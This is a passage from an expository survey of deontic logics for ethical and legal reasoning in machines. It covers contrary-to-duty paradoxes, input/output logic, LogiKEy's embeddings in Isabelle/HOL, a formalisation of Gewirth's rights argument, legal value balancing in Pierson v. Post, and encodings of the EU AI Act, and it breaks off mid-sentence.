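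Carmo and Jones revised their conditions in 2022, but *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2026) shows that a weaker form of the problem remains. In its example, a student called James ought to get an A if his grade is A or B, and a C if his grade is C or D. In both contexts, his grade ought to be "A or C". The revised conditions let one merge the two contexts, so given any grade from A to D, his grade ought to be "A or C". Narrowing then applies when an A is no longer possible. Given B, C or D, his grade ought to be C, even though a B is better.

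A company might similarly rank four responses to unlawful processing: erasing the data, anonymising them, restricting access, and doing nothing. If erasure were impossible, the company would by the same reasoning be obliged to restrict access rather than anonymise the data.

Kjos-Hanssen also classifies every finite model of the strongest version of Carmo and Jones's 1997 system. In the only interesting ones, a single world is bad and the only obligation is to avoid it. These models cannot represent Peter's case, which needs two unlawful worlds, one better than the other. He checked his results in the proof assistant Lean.

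### Norms as pairs

Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, does not rank worlds. It represents a norm as a pair (*condition*, *obligation*) with no truth value. This fits the law, since a statute can be in force or repealed but not true or false. The logic takes facts as inputs and produces obligations as outputs. *Subordination Algebras as Semantic Environment of Input/Output Logic* (2022) defines four output operations and stresses two differences from ordinary inference: an input need not be among the outputs, and an output need not be available as a new input.

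The simplest operation has three steps:

1. Take everything that follows logically from the facts.
2. Collect the obligation from each norm whose condition is among these consequences.
3. Add everything that follows logically from the collected obligations.

The norms about Peter's data are (⊤, lawful), (¬lawful, erase) and (lawful, ¬erase). The fact ¬lawful triggers the first two, so the output contains "lawful", "erase" and their consequences. The third norm, which requires keeping the data, is not triggered because its condition does not hold.

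The machine gets an unconditional instruction to erase the data, so factual detachment is built in. It can also detect the violation by comparing the output, which contains "lawful", with the input, which contains "¬lawful".

Some of the old problems return in other cases, such as the gentle murder paradox, where the output contains both "do not kill" and "kill gently". These are inconsistent, so in step 3 everything else becomes obligatory too.

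The contradiction in Peter's case also returns if outputs can serve as inputs, as they do in some of the operations:

```
1.  (⊤, lawful)                  lawfulness norm
2.  (lawful, ¬erase)             keeping norm
3.  (⊤, ¬erase)                  from 1 and 2, reusing an output
4.  (¬lawful, ¬erase)            from 3, strengthening the condition
5.  (¬lawful, erase)             erasure norm
6.  (¬lawful, erase ∧ ¬erase)    from 4 and 5, by conjunction
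7.  (¬lawful, killMary)          from 6, weakening the obligation
```

Reusing outputs is often sensible. If a company must appoint a data protection officer, and any company with an officer must publish the officer's contact details, most people would conclude that the company must publish them. Reuse is a problem in Peter's case because the derivation relies on a duty that the company has already violated.

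*Discursive Input/Output Logic* (Farjami, 2020) unites the norm-based approach with modal logic in an algebraic framework. In the algebraic version of input/output logic, statements are elements of a Boolean algebra, which has operations for "and", "or" and "not", and *a* ≤ *b* means that *a* entails *b*. The basic input/output operations collect each triggered obligation and everything it entails, but they do not combine obligations with each other.

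Without the conjunction rule, the derivation stops before line 6. The output contains "erase", "do not erase", and weaker statements such as "erase or notify Peter", but not "erase and do not erase", so Mary is safe. The conflict is visible and does no further damage, but something else has to resolve it. The operations also cannot combine harmless duties, such as erasing the data and notifying Peter, into a duty to do both unless the designer restores the conjunction rule and accepts the risk of line 6.

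*Correspondence and Inverse Correspondence for Input/Output Logic and Region-Based Theories of Space* (2024) extends this approach beyond classical logic to a broad class that includes modal and intuitionistic logics. Its results could also make input/output logics easier to use in LogiKEy. According to *Obligations and permissions, algebraically* (2024), one obstacle had been that input/output logics are defined by procedures rather than truth conditions.

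### Choosing a logic

In *Chisholm's Paradox and Conditional Oughts*, Saint Croix and Thomason (2014) argue that the paradox has resisted a definitive solution because it combines several problems, including how to formalise conditional oughts and how unconditional ones depend on context. If they are right, designers should choose a logic to suit the queries they expect. System E suits a designer who can state all the relevant facts in each query and rank the possible outcomes. Simple input/output logic is more convenient for a controller that needs an unconditional instruction, as long as the duties that still apply after a violation are compatible with the violated duty.

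Experimental evidence on which logic to use is limited. Farjami and colleagues had two language models translate ethical arguments into formulas, which a theorem prover then checked. They compared first-order logic, standard deontic logic, system E and Carmo and Jones's logic on 103 examples, 47 of which involved patterns typical of bioethics. Standard deontic logic did best, with GPT-4o reaching a valid explanation in 77.67% of cases. The models made syntax errors more often with system E and Carmo and Jones's logic. However, the examples tested classical, commonsense, default, modal and bioethical reasoning and had no separate category for violated duties, where standard deontic logic fails.

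## How LogiKEy builds logics inside higher-order logic

A designer unsure which deontic logic to choose would like to try several on the same problem. Normally each logic needs its own theorem prover, which takes experts a long time to write. LogiKEy avoids this by defining every deontic logic inside higher-order logic (HOL), which already has good provers and model finders. Its designers call this technique *shallow semantical embedding*. In *Many Logics, One Methodology*, Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto (2026) trace it to a side project that began around 2007. Researchers have since embedded modal, conditional, many-valued and deontic logics, among others.

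### Formulas as functions

In possible-worlds semantics, a formula can be true at one world and false at another. The embedding represents each formula as a function that takes a world and returns "true" or "false". In the three-world model of Peter's case, the company processes his data lawfully only in w1, so the formula "lawful" is the function that returns "true" for w1 and "false" for w2 and w3.

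The definition of each operator states its meaning. In the definitions below, "λw. A" stands for the function that takes a world w and returns A, and the words on the right ("not", "and", "for all") belong to HOL:

```
¬φ         =  λw. not φ(w)
φ ∧ ψ      =  λw. φ(w) and ψ(w)
□φ         =  λw. for all v, if R(w,v) then φ(v)
∀x φ(x)    =  λw. for all x, φ(x)(w)
valid(φ)   =  for all w, φ(w)
```

In standard deontic logic, □ means "it is obligatory that", and R(w,v) means that v is one of the acceptable worlds from the standpoint of w. Take the claim that the company ought to process the data lawfully and notify Peter. HOL turns it into an ordinary statement about worlds in three steps:

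```
valid(□(lawful ∧ notify))

for all w, (□(lawful ∧ notify))(w)

by the definition of valid
for all w and v, if R(w,v) then (lawful ∧ notify)(v)

by the definition of □
for all w and v, if R(w,v) then lawful(v) and notify(v)

by the definition of ∧
```

The last line contains no deontic operator, so a prover can work on it without being adapted to deontic logic. The software makes these replacements in the background, and the user types and reads only the formula at the top.

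To obtain standard deontic logic, the designer adds one postulate, that every world has at least one acceptable world. Axiom D, which rules out conflicting obligations, then becomes a theorem. The definitions alone are enough to derive axiom K and the rule that makes every theorem obligatory.

### A conditional obligation, step by step

In system E, O(ψ/φ) is true if ψ holds in all the best φ-worlds. Here R(v,y) means that v is at least as good as y, and the embedding needs two definitions:

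```
best(φ)  =  λv. φ(v) and for all y, if φ(y) then R(v,y)
O(ψ/φ)   =  λx. for all w, if best(φ)(w) then ψ(w)
```

The norm that the company should erase unlawfully processed data is O(erase/¬lawful). After HOL has replaced both definitions, it reads:

```
λx. for all w,
      if  (1) not lawful(w), and
          (2) for all y, if not lawful(y) then R(w,y)
      then erase(w)
```

In w1 the processing is lawful, so condition 1 fails. World w3 meets condition 1 but fails condition 2, because it is worse than w2, where the processing is also unlawful. Only w2 meets both conditions, and the company erases the data there, so the norm is true. The variable x does not appear after the first line, so a conditional obligation in system E has the same truth value at every world.

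### The Isabelle file

The complete embedding of system E by Benzmüller and colleagues takes about 30 lines in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which a user writes definitions and claims and the program checks every proof. The file declares a type for worlds and a name for the actual world. It then defines the propositional connectives and quantifiers, declares the relation R, and defines the best worlds and the conditional and unconditional obligation operators.

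The last definitions introduce two kinds of validity. A formula is *globally* valid if it is true at every world and *locally* valid if it is true at the actual one. In the file about Peter's data, the norms hold globally and the violation, unlawful processing, holds only locally. If a designer mistakenly made the violation hold globally, the norm requiring lawful processing could hold only if no world counted as best, and then everything would be obligatory.

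The file assumes nothing about R, so its theorems hold for every way of ranking worlds. A few test queries at the end show how a designer can explore further assumptions. A prover confirms that if R is transitive, the previous section's rule for adding facts to the condition of an obligation is valid. The model finder shows that the converse fails by producing a model in which the rule holds but R is not transitive.

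The file only gives names to functions that HOL already contains, so it cannot introduce a contradiction. The norms about Peter's data, however, are added as axioms, and in standard deontic logic they did produce a contradiction.

The technique works best for logics whose operators have truth conditions. Input/output logic instead defines obligations by a procedure, and Benzmüller and colleagues report only initial experiments with two of its operations.

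### What faithfulness guarantees

An embedding would be useless if HOL proved things about obligation that the original logic rejects. Benzmüller and colleagues therefore require a proof that each embedding is *faithful*. For system E, with ⌊φ⌋ as the translation of φ, the theorem is:

φ is valid in every preference model  if and only if  valid(⌊φ⌋) is valid in HOL.

The proof matches each ranking of worlds with a model of HOL in which the same formulas are true. So if a prover proves the translation of a formula, the formula is valid in system E. Conversely, the translation of every valid formula of system E is provable in HOL, although a prover may run out of time before it finds the proof. The converse depends on Henkin's semantics for HOL, which admits models that contain only some of the possible functions. Complete proof systems exist for Henkin's semantics, but Gödel's incompleteness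 theorem rules them out for the standard semantics.

Benzmüller and colleagues proved the theorem on paper, so it covers the mathematical definition but not the code that implements it. If a programmer left the condition φ(v) out of the definition of best(φ), a world in which φ is false could count as one of the best φ-worlds, and O(φ/φ), an axiom of system E, would fail. To catch such bugs, Benzmüller and colleagues recommend using provers to derive a logic's axioms from its embedding and running benchmark problems.

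If a programmer swapped v and y in R(v,y), "best" would mean "worst", and these tests would not detect the mistake. All the axioms would still hold, because system E allows any relation as R, including one that ranks worlds backwards. The mistake would appear only after the designer entered a particular ranking. With the three worlds of Peter's case, the program would conclude that the company ought to process his data unlawfully and keep it.

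Faithfulness is also no evidence that a logic suits ethics. The embedding of standard deontic logic is faithful, yet it yielded the obligation to kill Mary. The theorem for system E covers only formulas without quantifiers, so it does not cover the file's norms about Peter's data, which apply to every data item.

### Formulas as data

In a shallow embedding, a formula is a function from worlds to truth values. "Lawful" and "not not lawful" are the same function, so it is impossible inside HOL to count the operators in a formula or prove a claim about all formulas of the logic. This is why the faithfulness proofs were done on paper.

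A *deep embedding* stores formulas as data. For propositional modal logic, the definition is:

```
formula  =  atom a
         |  Not formula
         |  Implies formula formula
         |  Box formula
```

A separate function works through this structure to compute whether a formula is true at a given world. "Lawful" and "not not lawful" are now different data, although they are true at the same worlds. But proofs about such data often need induction, which is hard to automate.

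Benzmüller (2025), in *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL*, developed both kinds side by side for propositional modal logic. He compared the deep embedding with two shallow ones:

- In the *maximal* version, a formula is a function of everything that its truth depends on: the set of worlds, the accessibility relation, the valuation (which atoms are true at which worlds) and the current world.
- In the *minimal* version, a formula is a function of the current world alone, as in the file for system E, and the rest stays fixed in the background.

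The minimal version works because evaluating □ involves other worlds but never changes the set of worlds, the accessibility relation or the valuation. The automatic provers also did best with this version, finding 36 of 38 proofs, compared with 33 for the deep embedding. Benzmüller warns, though, that such simple examples are not conclusive.

The deep embedding represents formulas as data, so faithfulness can be stated in HOL as a theorem about all formulas. Two functions translate each deep formula into its shallow counterparts. Isabelle then proves automatically, by induction on the structure of the formula, that the deep formula and each translation are true at the same worlds. The proof is about the definitions in the file itself, so a typing error in a shallow definition would make it fail. A reader still has to check that the deep embedding matches the textbook, but this is easy because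 the two look almost the same.

This work does not yet cover most deontic logics, though the theorem for the maximal version holds for every accessibility relation, including those that standard deontic logic allows. *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL* (Benzmüller and Kirchner, 2026) extends the method to quantifiers over individuals. There the deep and minimal versions are harder to connect, because a countable supply of variables cannot name every individual in an uncountable domain. The bibliography of *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) lists similar work on monadic second-order logic, which can quantify over sets. The published guarantee for system E's conditional obligations is still the proof on paper.

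### Three layers

LogiKEy divides the work into three layers, each building on the one before. The 2026 account by Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto adds HOL as layer L0.

| Layer | Contents | Working steps |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Logics and combinations of logics | Select a logic and a semantics; automate it in HOL; assess it with provers and model finders; prove it faithful; explore what follows; run benchmarks |
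| L2 | Ethical and legal theories | Select a theory; analyse it; choose a logic that meets its needs; formalise it, with frequent checks; explore what follows |
| L3 | Applications | Select a scenario; choose a component to govern the machine; install the theory and reasoner in it; test offline, then in practice |

The analysis at L2 determines what the logic must be able to express. For example, the traffic rule "every driver who causes an accident must stay until the police arrive" requires a quantifier for "every", an obligation operator for "must", and some treatment of time for "until". The designer also has to decide how much detail to keep. A single true-or-false statement for the whole rule would be easy to reason with but would not distinguish between drivers.

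At L3, offline tests check whether the reasoner answers sample queries correctly and fast enough, and whether it can determine if a proposed action complies with the theory. Benzmüller and colleagues name self-driving cars and smart homes as possible applications, but in 2020 they left deployment to future work.

A project can start at any layer. For instance, the formalisation of Alan Gewirth's moral theory started at L2 and led its designers to combine Carmo and Jones's logic with a logic for words such as "I". Benzmüller and colleagues expect fewer projects to start at L1 as the library of ready-made logics grows.

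### When a failure above changes the logic below

If a check fails, the designer goes back to an earlier step, possibly in a lower layer. In Peter's case, the contradiction appeared among the facts and norms at L2. The designers replaced standard deontic logic with system E at L1 rather than drop a norm.

The people, data items, facts and questions stayed the same, but all three norms had to change. The erasure norm, for example, changed from `¬lawful → O erase` to `O(erase/¬lawful)`. Someone who replaces the logic therefore has to import a different file and also decide how to express each sentence of the law in the new logic.

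Encoding the European AI Act led to a similar series of changes in the logic used. In *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025) began by encoding Article 5, which prohibits certain AI systems, in standard deontic logic, and the provers and the model finder handled this encoding correctly. They used a logic with conditional obligations for provisions that apply after a violation. They also embedded a logic of time and agency to express who acts and who has the obligation.

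A student project embedded T-STIT, a temporal logic of agency. The model finder did not respond because T-STIT requires infinite models, and Isabelle's model finders search only for finite ones. A designer who relies on countermodels would have to choose another logic, even if T-STIT described the situation better.

### The argument for keeping the logic replaceable

Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto defend *logical pluralism*, by which they mean keeping the logic a "negotiable parameter" that designers can examine, revise and exchange. They contrast this with *logical imperialism*, their term for adopting one logic as the fixed basis for everything. They object that a fixed logic makes alternatives harder to try and hides assumptions from people who build on it later.

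Their example is division by zero. Some mathematical libraries define 1/0 as 0, which lets a prover rewrite (x+y)/z as x/z + y/z without checking that z is not zero. It also makes "there is a number that equals 1/0" a theorem. Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto accept the convention as useful but fear that later users, including AI systems, will take it for neutral mathematics. Axiom D, the assumption that duties never conflict, is a comparable case in ethics. A library built on standard deontic logic would contain it, and someone who only used the library might never notice.

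The paper applies the method mainly to metaphysics, particularly Gödel's argument for the existence of God, so it is only indirect evidence about ethical machines.

#### Why not one rich foundation?

One could choose a single logic rich enough for every purpose instead of keeping the logic open. Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto consider Edward Zalta's *Principia Logico-Metaphysica* the most serious proposal of this kind. It aims to be a foundation for both mathematics and metaphysics, and it distinguishes two ways of having a property. Ordinary objects *exemplify* properties, while abstract objects can also *encode* them. On this view, Sherlock Holmes encodes being a detective, although no detective of that name ever existed.

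They object that users of such a rich system must accept many disputed ideas, including this distinction. They also argue that the system is a theory, while LogiKEy is a method for comparing theories. As evidence they cite Kirchner's embedding of Zalta's system in HOL, which revealed that a known paradox had returned unnoticed. The system has since been corrected.

The rediscovered paradox is a good reason to examine a foundation from outside. The distinction between a theory and a method is less helpful to someone building a care robot, because the robot has to run on a particular logic, and pluralism does not determine which one. Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto concede that a single, well-understood classical foundation may be best for verifying industrial systems. A finished ethical reasoner in a car or a hospital may be closer to that case than to metaphysics. Their argument for pluralism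 is strongest during design, while people still disagree about how obligations work.

LogiKEy also has a fixed foundation, since every embedded logic depends on HOL. Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto reply that they chose HOL for practical reasons, chiefly its mature provers, and that another sufficiently strong logic could replace it. The history of Isabelle suggests that switching may be hard in practice. Its creator, Lawrence Paulson, designed it to host many logics on a minimal base, but nearly all of its libraries and tools now use Isabelle/HOL.

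#### Why not one efficient logic?

Researchers in knowledge representation usually prefer small, specialised logics with fast reasoners, and they have reason to doubt HOL because no algorithm can decide every question in it. Benzmüller and colleagues answer that translating an easy problem into HOL need not make it hard. For example, the translation of □(φ ∧ ψ) falls within a decidable part of HOL called the guarded fragment. Isabelle can pass such problems to specialised solvers.

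A specialised reasoner may be faster, but it limits the designer to one account of obligation. Benzmüller and colleagues raise this objection to a reasoner that Guido Governatori's group built for a logic in which rules have exceptions. Hosting all the logics in one system also makes comparisons fairer, because differences in the results are less likely to come from differences in the software. Farjami and colleagues relied on this when they compared four logics on the same ethical arguments.

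### Two kinds of modularity

In the four-model framework of Berreby and colleagues, a designer can replace the definition of a cause, the good or the right, but the framework always uses answer set programming. In LogiKEy, the designer can also replace the logic itself. The definitions of the good and the right would both belong to LogiKEy's second layer.

Replacing a component takes more work in LogiKEy than in the four-model framework. Berreby and colleagues could redefine the good in the doctor's case without changing the facts or the principles, but switching from standard deontic logic to system E in LogiKEy meant rewriting all the norms. The four-model framework also includes an event motor and a causal motor, and LogiKEy's layers have no ready-made equivalent of either. To apply the doctrine of double effect, a LogiKEy designer would have to write an account of causes at L2 or add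 a suitable logic at L1.

The two frameworks also handle missing information differently. The logic program permits pushing a man off a bridge if nobody has recorded that the push kills him. A theory in HOL would normally leave open whether the push is permitted, and a model finder could produce one model in which it is permitted and another in which it is forbidden.

Adding an axiom to a theory in HOL never removes a theorem, whereas adding information to the logic program can remove a verdict. The embedded logic therefore has to provide for exceptions. System E does this by allowing an obligation that holds under one condition to fail under a more specific one.

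## From a logic to an ethical or legal theory

A deontic logic gives rules for reasoning about obligations but does not specify what is obligatory. Someone has to add an ethical or legal theory, and most such theories are written only in ordinary language, in books and statutes. Researchers have used LogiKEy to formalise an argument for human rights, a theory of how courts weigh values, and parts of the European AI Act.

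### Gewirth's argument from action to rights

The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive morality from the bare fact that people act for purposes. According to his *Principle of Generic Consistency*, every agent must rationally accept that it and all other agents have rights to freedom and well-being. Gewirth thought that agents who reject the principle contradict the fact that they are agents. If he was right, the principle binds even a complete egoist.

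These are the main steps, with the numbering from Deryck Beyleveld's book on the argument:

- (1) I act voluntarily for some purpose.
- (2) That purpose is good, in the sense that I value it.
- (3) I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatsoever.
- (4) My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
- (5) I have a claim right to my freedom and well-being.
- (13) Every purposive agent has a claim right to its freedom and well-being.

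Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, turned the argument into a proof that Isabelle can check. They were partly motivated by András Kornai's 2014 proposal to use the principle as a safeguard for artificial general intelligence. A machine that recognised itself and humans as agents would have to respect human rights or contradict itself. The safeguard would work only if the argument is valid and the machine accepts its premises.

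### The logic that the argument needs

Gewirth argues from the agent's own viewpoint, so his argument uses the word "I", whose reference changes with the speaker. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller therefore combined Carmo and Jones's logic of obligation with part of David Kaplan's logic of *indexicals*, which are words such as "I", "here" and "now". They also added quantifiers over individuals, purposes and properties, because step 3 concerns every purpose.

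In the combined logic, the truth of a formula depends on a *context* as well as a world. A context here is a speaker together with the world in which he or she speaks. (Kaplan's contexts also include a place and a time.) There are now two ways for a formula to be valid:

```
valid(φ)    =  for all contexts c and worlds w, φ(c,w)
apriori(φ)  =  for all contexts c, φ(c, the world of c)
```

Kaplan's best-known example is "I am here now". Whoever says it speaks truly, but the speaker could have been somewhere else, so the sentence is true a priori without being necessary. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller use this kind of validity to represent Gewirth's claim that agents must make certain judgements simply because they are agents.

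### The premises and the proof

An *agent* is anyone who acts for some purpose. The proof rests on these axioms, where *a* is any individual and φ is any state of affairs:

| Name | Axiom | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | If *a* is an agent, then it is a priori that *a* is an agent | Added |
| Good 1 | If *a* acts for a purpose, that purpose is good for *a* | Gewirth |
| Good 2 | If a purpose is good for *a*, so is whatever *a* needs to achieve it | Gewirth |
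| Good 3 | If φ is possible, then φ is obligatory given that it is a priori that φ is good for *a* | Added |
| Need | *a* needs freedom and well-being for every purpose | Gewirth |
| Contingency | *a* could have freedom and well-being, and could lack them | Gewirth's description, which the logic requires |
| Ought to can | If φ ought to be the case, then φ ought to be possible | Added, from a remark by Gewirth |
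| Interference | Someone interferes with φ exactly when φ is not actually possible | Added |

The contingency axiom is there because nothing necessary or impossible can be obligatory in Carmo and Jones's logic. The definition of a right uses their operator for ideal obligations, written O here:

RightTo(a, F)  =  O(for all b, b does not interfere with F(a))

Ann has a right to be free if it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with her being free. This definition does not assign the duty to anyone in particular.

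The last part of the proof goes from a good to a right:

```
1. It is a priori that my freedom and well-being are good for me.
2. I ought to have them.                      Good 3, Contingency
3. It ought to be possible for me to have them.     Ought to can
4. Nobody ought to interfere with my having them.   Interference
5. I have a claim right to them.             definition of a right
```

Work with the provers exposed gaps in Gewirth's argument. He never states Good 3 or the interference axiom. The familiar principle that "ought" implies "can" was too weak for step 3, so Fuenmayor and Benzmüller replaced it with "ought implies ought to can". They also had to make the interference axiom true at every world. When they required only a priori truth, the provers and model finders could neither prove nor refute the argument.

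With all the axioms in place, Isabelle checks the whole proof in under a second on an ordinary laptop. The model finder Nitpick found a model of the axioms with one individual, one context and two worlds, so they are consistent.

### An axiom that is stronger than it looks

A comment in the proof file, *Theory GewirthArgument*, describes Good 3 as "the weakest implicit premise we could come up with so far". The axiom was meant to express that an agent ought to pursue something only if it is good for the agent a priori, which is a demanding condition. However, it has a much stronger effect in Carmo and Jones's logic.

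In that logic, a conditional obligation is true only if there is a world where its condition and its content both hold. Good 3 makes such an obligation true for every possible φ, so there must be a world where the condition "it is a priori that φ is good for *a*" holds. This condition has the same truth value at every world, so it holds at all of them, and every possible state of affairs is good a priori for every individual.

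The rest of the proof then works for any contingent property. If Ann could own the Eiffel Tower and could also not own it, she has a claim right to own it. She also has a claim right to lack freedom and well-being.

The published proof relies on this effect. It assumes that I act for a purpose and derives that the purpose is good for me, but the later steps that establish the right use neither statement. Instead, the prover uses Good 3 and the possibility of freedom and well-being to derive that something is good for me. The axioms therefore give the right to every individual, whether or not it acts, and the proof does not need Gewirth's starting point.

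A small change would repair this by making Good 3 apply only if φ really is good for *a* a priori. The proof then depends on Gewirth's premises again. If I act for a purpose, the agency axiom implies that I act for some purpose in every context. By Good 1, Good 2 and the need axiom, freedom and well-being are then good for me in every context, and so good for me a priori. The revised Good 3 therefore applies, and the proof continues as before, but the right to lack freedom no longer follows.

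Isabelle verified that the conclusion follows from the axioms, and it still does. But neither that check nor the consistency test could show that an axiom meant more than its designers intended.

### What the proof leaves in dispute

Even a repaired proof would not settle the philosophical argument. Beyleveld acknowledges in *The principle of generic consistency as the supreme principle of human rights* (2012) that Gewirth's claim has met with "widespread scepticism". Alasdair MacIntyre raised a leading objection to the move from step 4 to step 5 in *After Virtue* (1981), arguing that needing something is quite different from having a right to it, because rights presuppose socially established rules. My rival can agree that I need my freedom for everything I do and still see no reason not to interfere with it.

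In the formal version, this dispute concerns Good 3, where the condition is about what is good *for a* but the obligation is not relative to anyone. A sceptic could accept that I ought to pursue my freedom from my own point of view, but deny that it simply ought to be the case that I am free. If there were a separate "ought" for each agent's point of view, the proof would show at most that, from my point of view, others ought not to interfere. Another premise would be needed to give them a reason to comply.

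Gewirth's defenders reply that all agents must make the same judgement about themselves, so consistency requires them to accept it from others. In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018) first proved only that every agent can truly say "I have a right to freedom and well-being". In April 2019 they added a proof of the stronger claim that, from every agent's standpoint, all agents have this right. They correctly point out that the step from "I" to "everyone" is purely logical, as Gewirth wanted, but the step is easy because the axioms are already about all individuals. In the stronger proof, "I" is an ordinary variable that can stand for anyone.

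The interference axiom is also open to dispute. If an avalanche traps a climber so that she cannot be free, the axiom implies that somebody has interfered with her. To separate accidents from wrongs, a designer would need a theory of causation like those discussed earlier.

### Weighing legal values

Gewirth derives rights from a single principle, whereas courts often have to choose between several legitimate values. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Lomfeld (2020), in *Encoding Legal Balancing*, formalised a theory of such choices by Bertram Lomfeld, a lawyer and legal philosopher. Lomfeld compared legislation, court decisions and scholarly writing from several legal systems and arranged the values he found under four headings:

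| Basic value | Legal principles |
|---|---|
| Freedom | Will (free choice), responsibility |
| Security | Stability, reliance (social trust) |
| Utility | Efficiency (overall welfare), gain (individual benefit) |
| Equality | Fairness (equal opportunity), equity (equal distribution) |

Freedom is opposed to security, and utility to equality. The theory has no fixed ranking of these values. Instead, each legal rule determines which value takes priority under certain conditions:

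(E₁ ∧ E₂) → A > B

Here E₁ and E₂ are facts, and A > B means that value A outweighs value B. For example, if there is a pandemic and a voluntary shutdown has failed, health security outweighs freedom of movement, which justifies a compulsory lockdown.

Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Lomfeld gave "outweighs" a precise meaning using a logic that ranks possible worlds from worse to better. They encoded eight definitions of preference and found only two that behaved properly when several values combine. Under one of these definitions, A outweighs B if, for every world in which B is respected, there is a better world in which A is respected.

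This approach needs no numerical weights, which were hard to justify in the doctor's case. A lawyer can defend "stability outweighs will when someone takes a wild animal" by citing a precedent, though someone still has to decide which precedent applies.

### The case of the fox

*Pierson v. Post* is a New York case from 1805. Post was hunting a fox with hounds on public land when Pierson killed it and carried it off. Post sued, and the court ruled for Pierson. In a later version of the formalisation, the argument for Pierson takes these steps:

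```
1. The fox roams free, so someone has taken a wild animal.
2. When someone takes a wild animal, stability for one party
   outweighs will for the other.
3. Post pursued the fox, so he intended to possess it.
   A ruling for Post promotes his will.
4. Pierson caught the fox, so he possessed it.
   A ruling for Pierson promotes stability.
5. The court must rule for one of them.
6. The court ought to rule for Pierson.
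```

Stability favours Pierson because physical possession is a visible sign of ownership that everyone can recognise, while an intention to possess is not.

The formal definition of "promotes" implies that, in every better world, the court rules for a party exactly when it is possible to respect the value that this ruling promotes. If the court rules for Post in some better world, it is possible to respect Post's will there. By step 2 it is then also possible to respect stability on Pierson's side, so the court rules for Pierson. If the court does not rule for Post, it rules for Pierson by step 5. The court therefore rules for Pierson in every better world, which is what "ought to rule for Pierson" means here. Isabelle found the proof automatically.

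It also found a proof for Post from different assumptions. Post's side can argue that a fox pursued closely by a professional hunter with large hounds no longer roams free and is already in the hunter's possession, or nearly so, and that the rule about wild animals therefore does not apply. Post's side also adds a new rule for hunting, under which efficiency and will together outweigh stability. The judge who dissented in 1805 supported such a rule on the grounds that foxes damage farms, so the public benefits when hunters kill them.

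Both proofs are valid, but the two sides disagree about whether the fox was still roaming free and which value should take priority. Terms such as "possession" have *open texture*, the legal term for meaning that is not fully settled in advance, often because legislators or judges want to leave room for cases they cannot foresee. The program can work out what follows from each reading but has no basis for choosing between them.

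The formalisation also covers a case in which the priority is reversed. A parrot named Chester escaped from the ASPCA, an animal welfare society, and a man named Conti caught him. The court returned Chester to the society. For domestic animals, the owner's responsibility and reliance on ownership outweigh the stability of possession, so catching the animal does not give the finder a right to keep it. In the program, the designers only have to classify Chester as domestic for the rule on domestic animals to apply.

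These results agree with the courts' decisions, but they are weak evidence that the program could predict new rulings. Its designers had already written the two priority rules into its legal knowledge, and they refined the definition of "promotes" by testing it repeatedly on wild-animal cases.

The encoding may also lose a distinction needed in Pierson v. Post. In Lomfeld's theory, stability combines security and utility, with security more important, but the program stores each principle as an unordered set. Efficiency is the collective form of utility, and security is the collective value, so efficiency would combine utility with security and be stored as the same set as stability. The program would then be unable to distinguish the public benefit of killing foxes from the legal certainty that favours Pierson.

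### The European AI Act

The theories of Gewirth and Lomfeld are the work of individual scholars, who can explain what they meant. A statute has many authors, and its wording is binding even where it is awkward. Before encoding the AI Act, the researchers behind *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* read it several times to find out what kinds of statement it contains and which logics could express them:

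| Kind of statement | Example | Suggested logic |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation, prohibition or permission | High-risk AI systems must meet the Act's requirements | Standard deontic logic |
| Contrary-to-duty obligation | The provider of a system that does not conform must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it | Carmo and Jones's logic, or system E |
| Duty of a particular agent | Providers must have a quality management system | STIT logic, which can express that an agent "sees to it that" something is the case |
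| Belief | A provider has a duty if it thinks that its system does not conform | Epistemic logic |
| Time | Importers must check a system before they place it on the market | Temporal logic |
| Exception | Police may not use real-time facial recognition and similar systems in public places, unless strictly necessary for listed purposes | Non-monotonic logic |
| Vagueness | "strictly necessary", "to the extent to which" | Fuzzy logic, in which statements can be true to a degree |

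One sentence often combines several of these. Article 20 requires a provider to take corrective action immediately if it considers, or has reason to consider, that its system does not conform. This duty applies to a particular agent and depends on a belief, a violation and time.

Some of the suggested logics fit only part of the text. Article 20 also applies to a provider that has good reason to think its system breaks the rules but does not think so, and a logic of knowledge and belief alone would not capture that duty. Fuzzy logic could express that police surveillance is "necessary to degree 0.7", but, as with weights, someone would have to choose that number and the threshold for "strictly necessary".

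The simpler rules that Lawniczak and Benzmüller encoded, including prohibitions and duties that apply after a violation, worked well. Isabelle proved from the properties of an example system that the system falls under a prohibition. When they left out one of those properties, Nitpick found a countermodel.

Duties of particular agents were harder to represent. Nitpick found no model for an existing logic of agency and time, much as had happened with T-STIT. Lawniczak and Benzmüller then extended Carmo and Jones's logic in two ways. The first used a separate operator for each type of agent, such as "provider" or "importer". It handled duties that apply after a violation, but could not express duties that depend on an agent's characteristics or relations to others. The second used a single operator that takes the agent as an input. It was more flexible but handled violated duties poorly, and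 Nitpick found no model with more than one possible world. The experiments did not cover beliefs, time, exceptions or vagueness.

### Choices hidden in the encoding

Even the rules that worked required interpreting the law. Under the Act, an authority may authorise only certification bodies that meet certain requirements, and must investigate if a body no longer meets them. On one reading, the body only had to meet the requirements before it was authorised. The investigation is then an ordinary duty, and the logic needs a way to express "before". On the other reading, the body must always meet the requirements, and the duty to investigate arises from a violation. Lawniczak and Benzmüller describe both options.

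To fit the standard pattern for contrary-to-duty problems, Lawniczak and Benzmüller add a rule that the provider of a high-risk system *must not* take corrective action if the system complies. In the code, this becomes a duty not to inform the authorities of non-compliance. The passages they quote from the Act contain no such ban, and a cautious provider might have good reasons to improve a system that already complies. They mention that "need not" might be a better reading than "must not".

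The encoding of Article 5, which prohibits certain AI systems, differs from the Act in ways that they do not mention:

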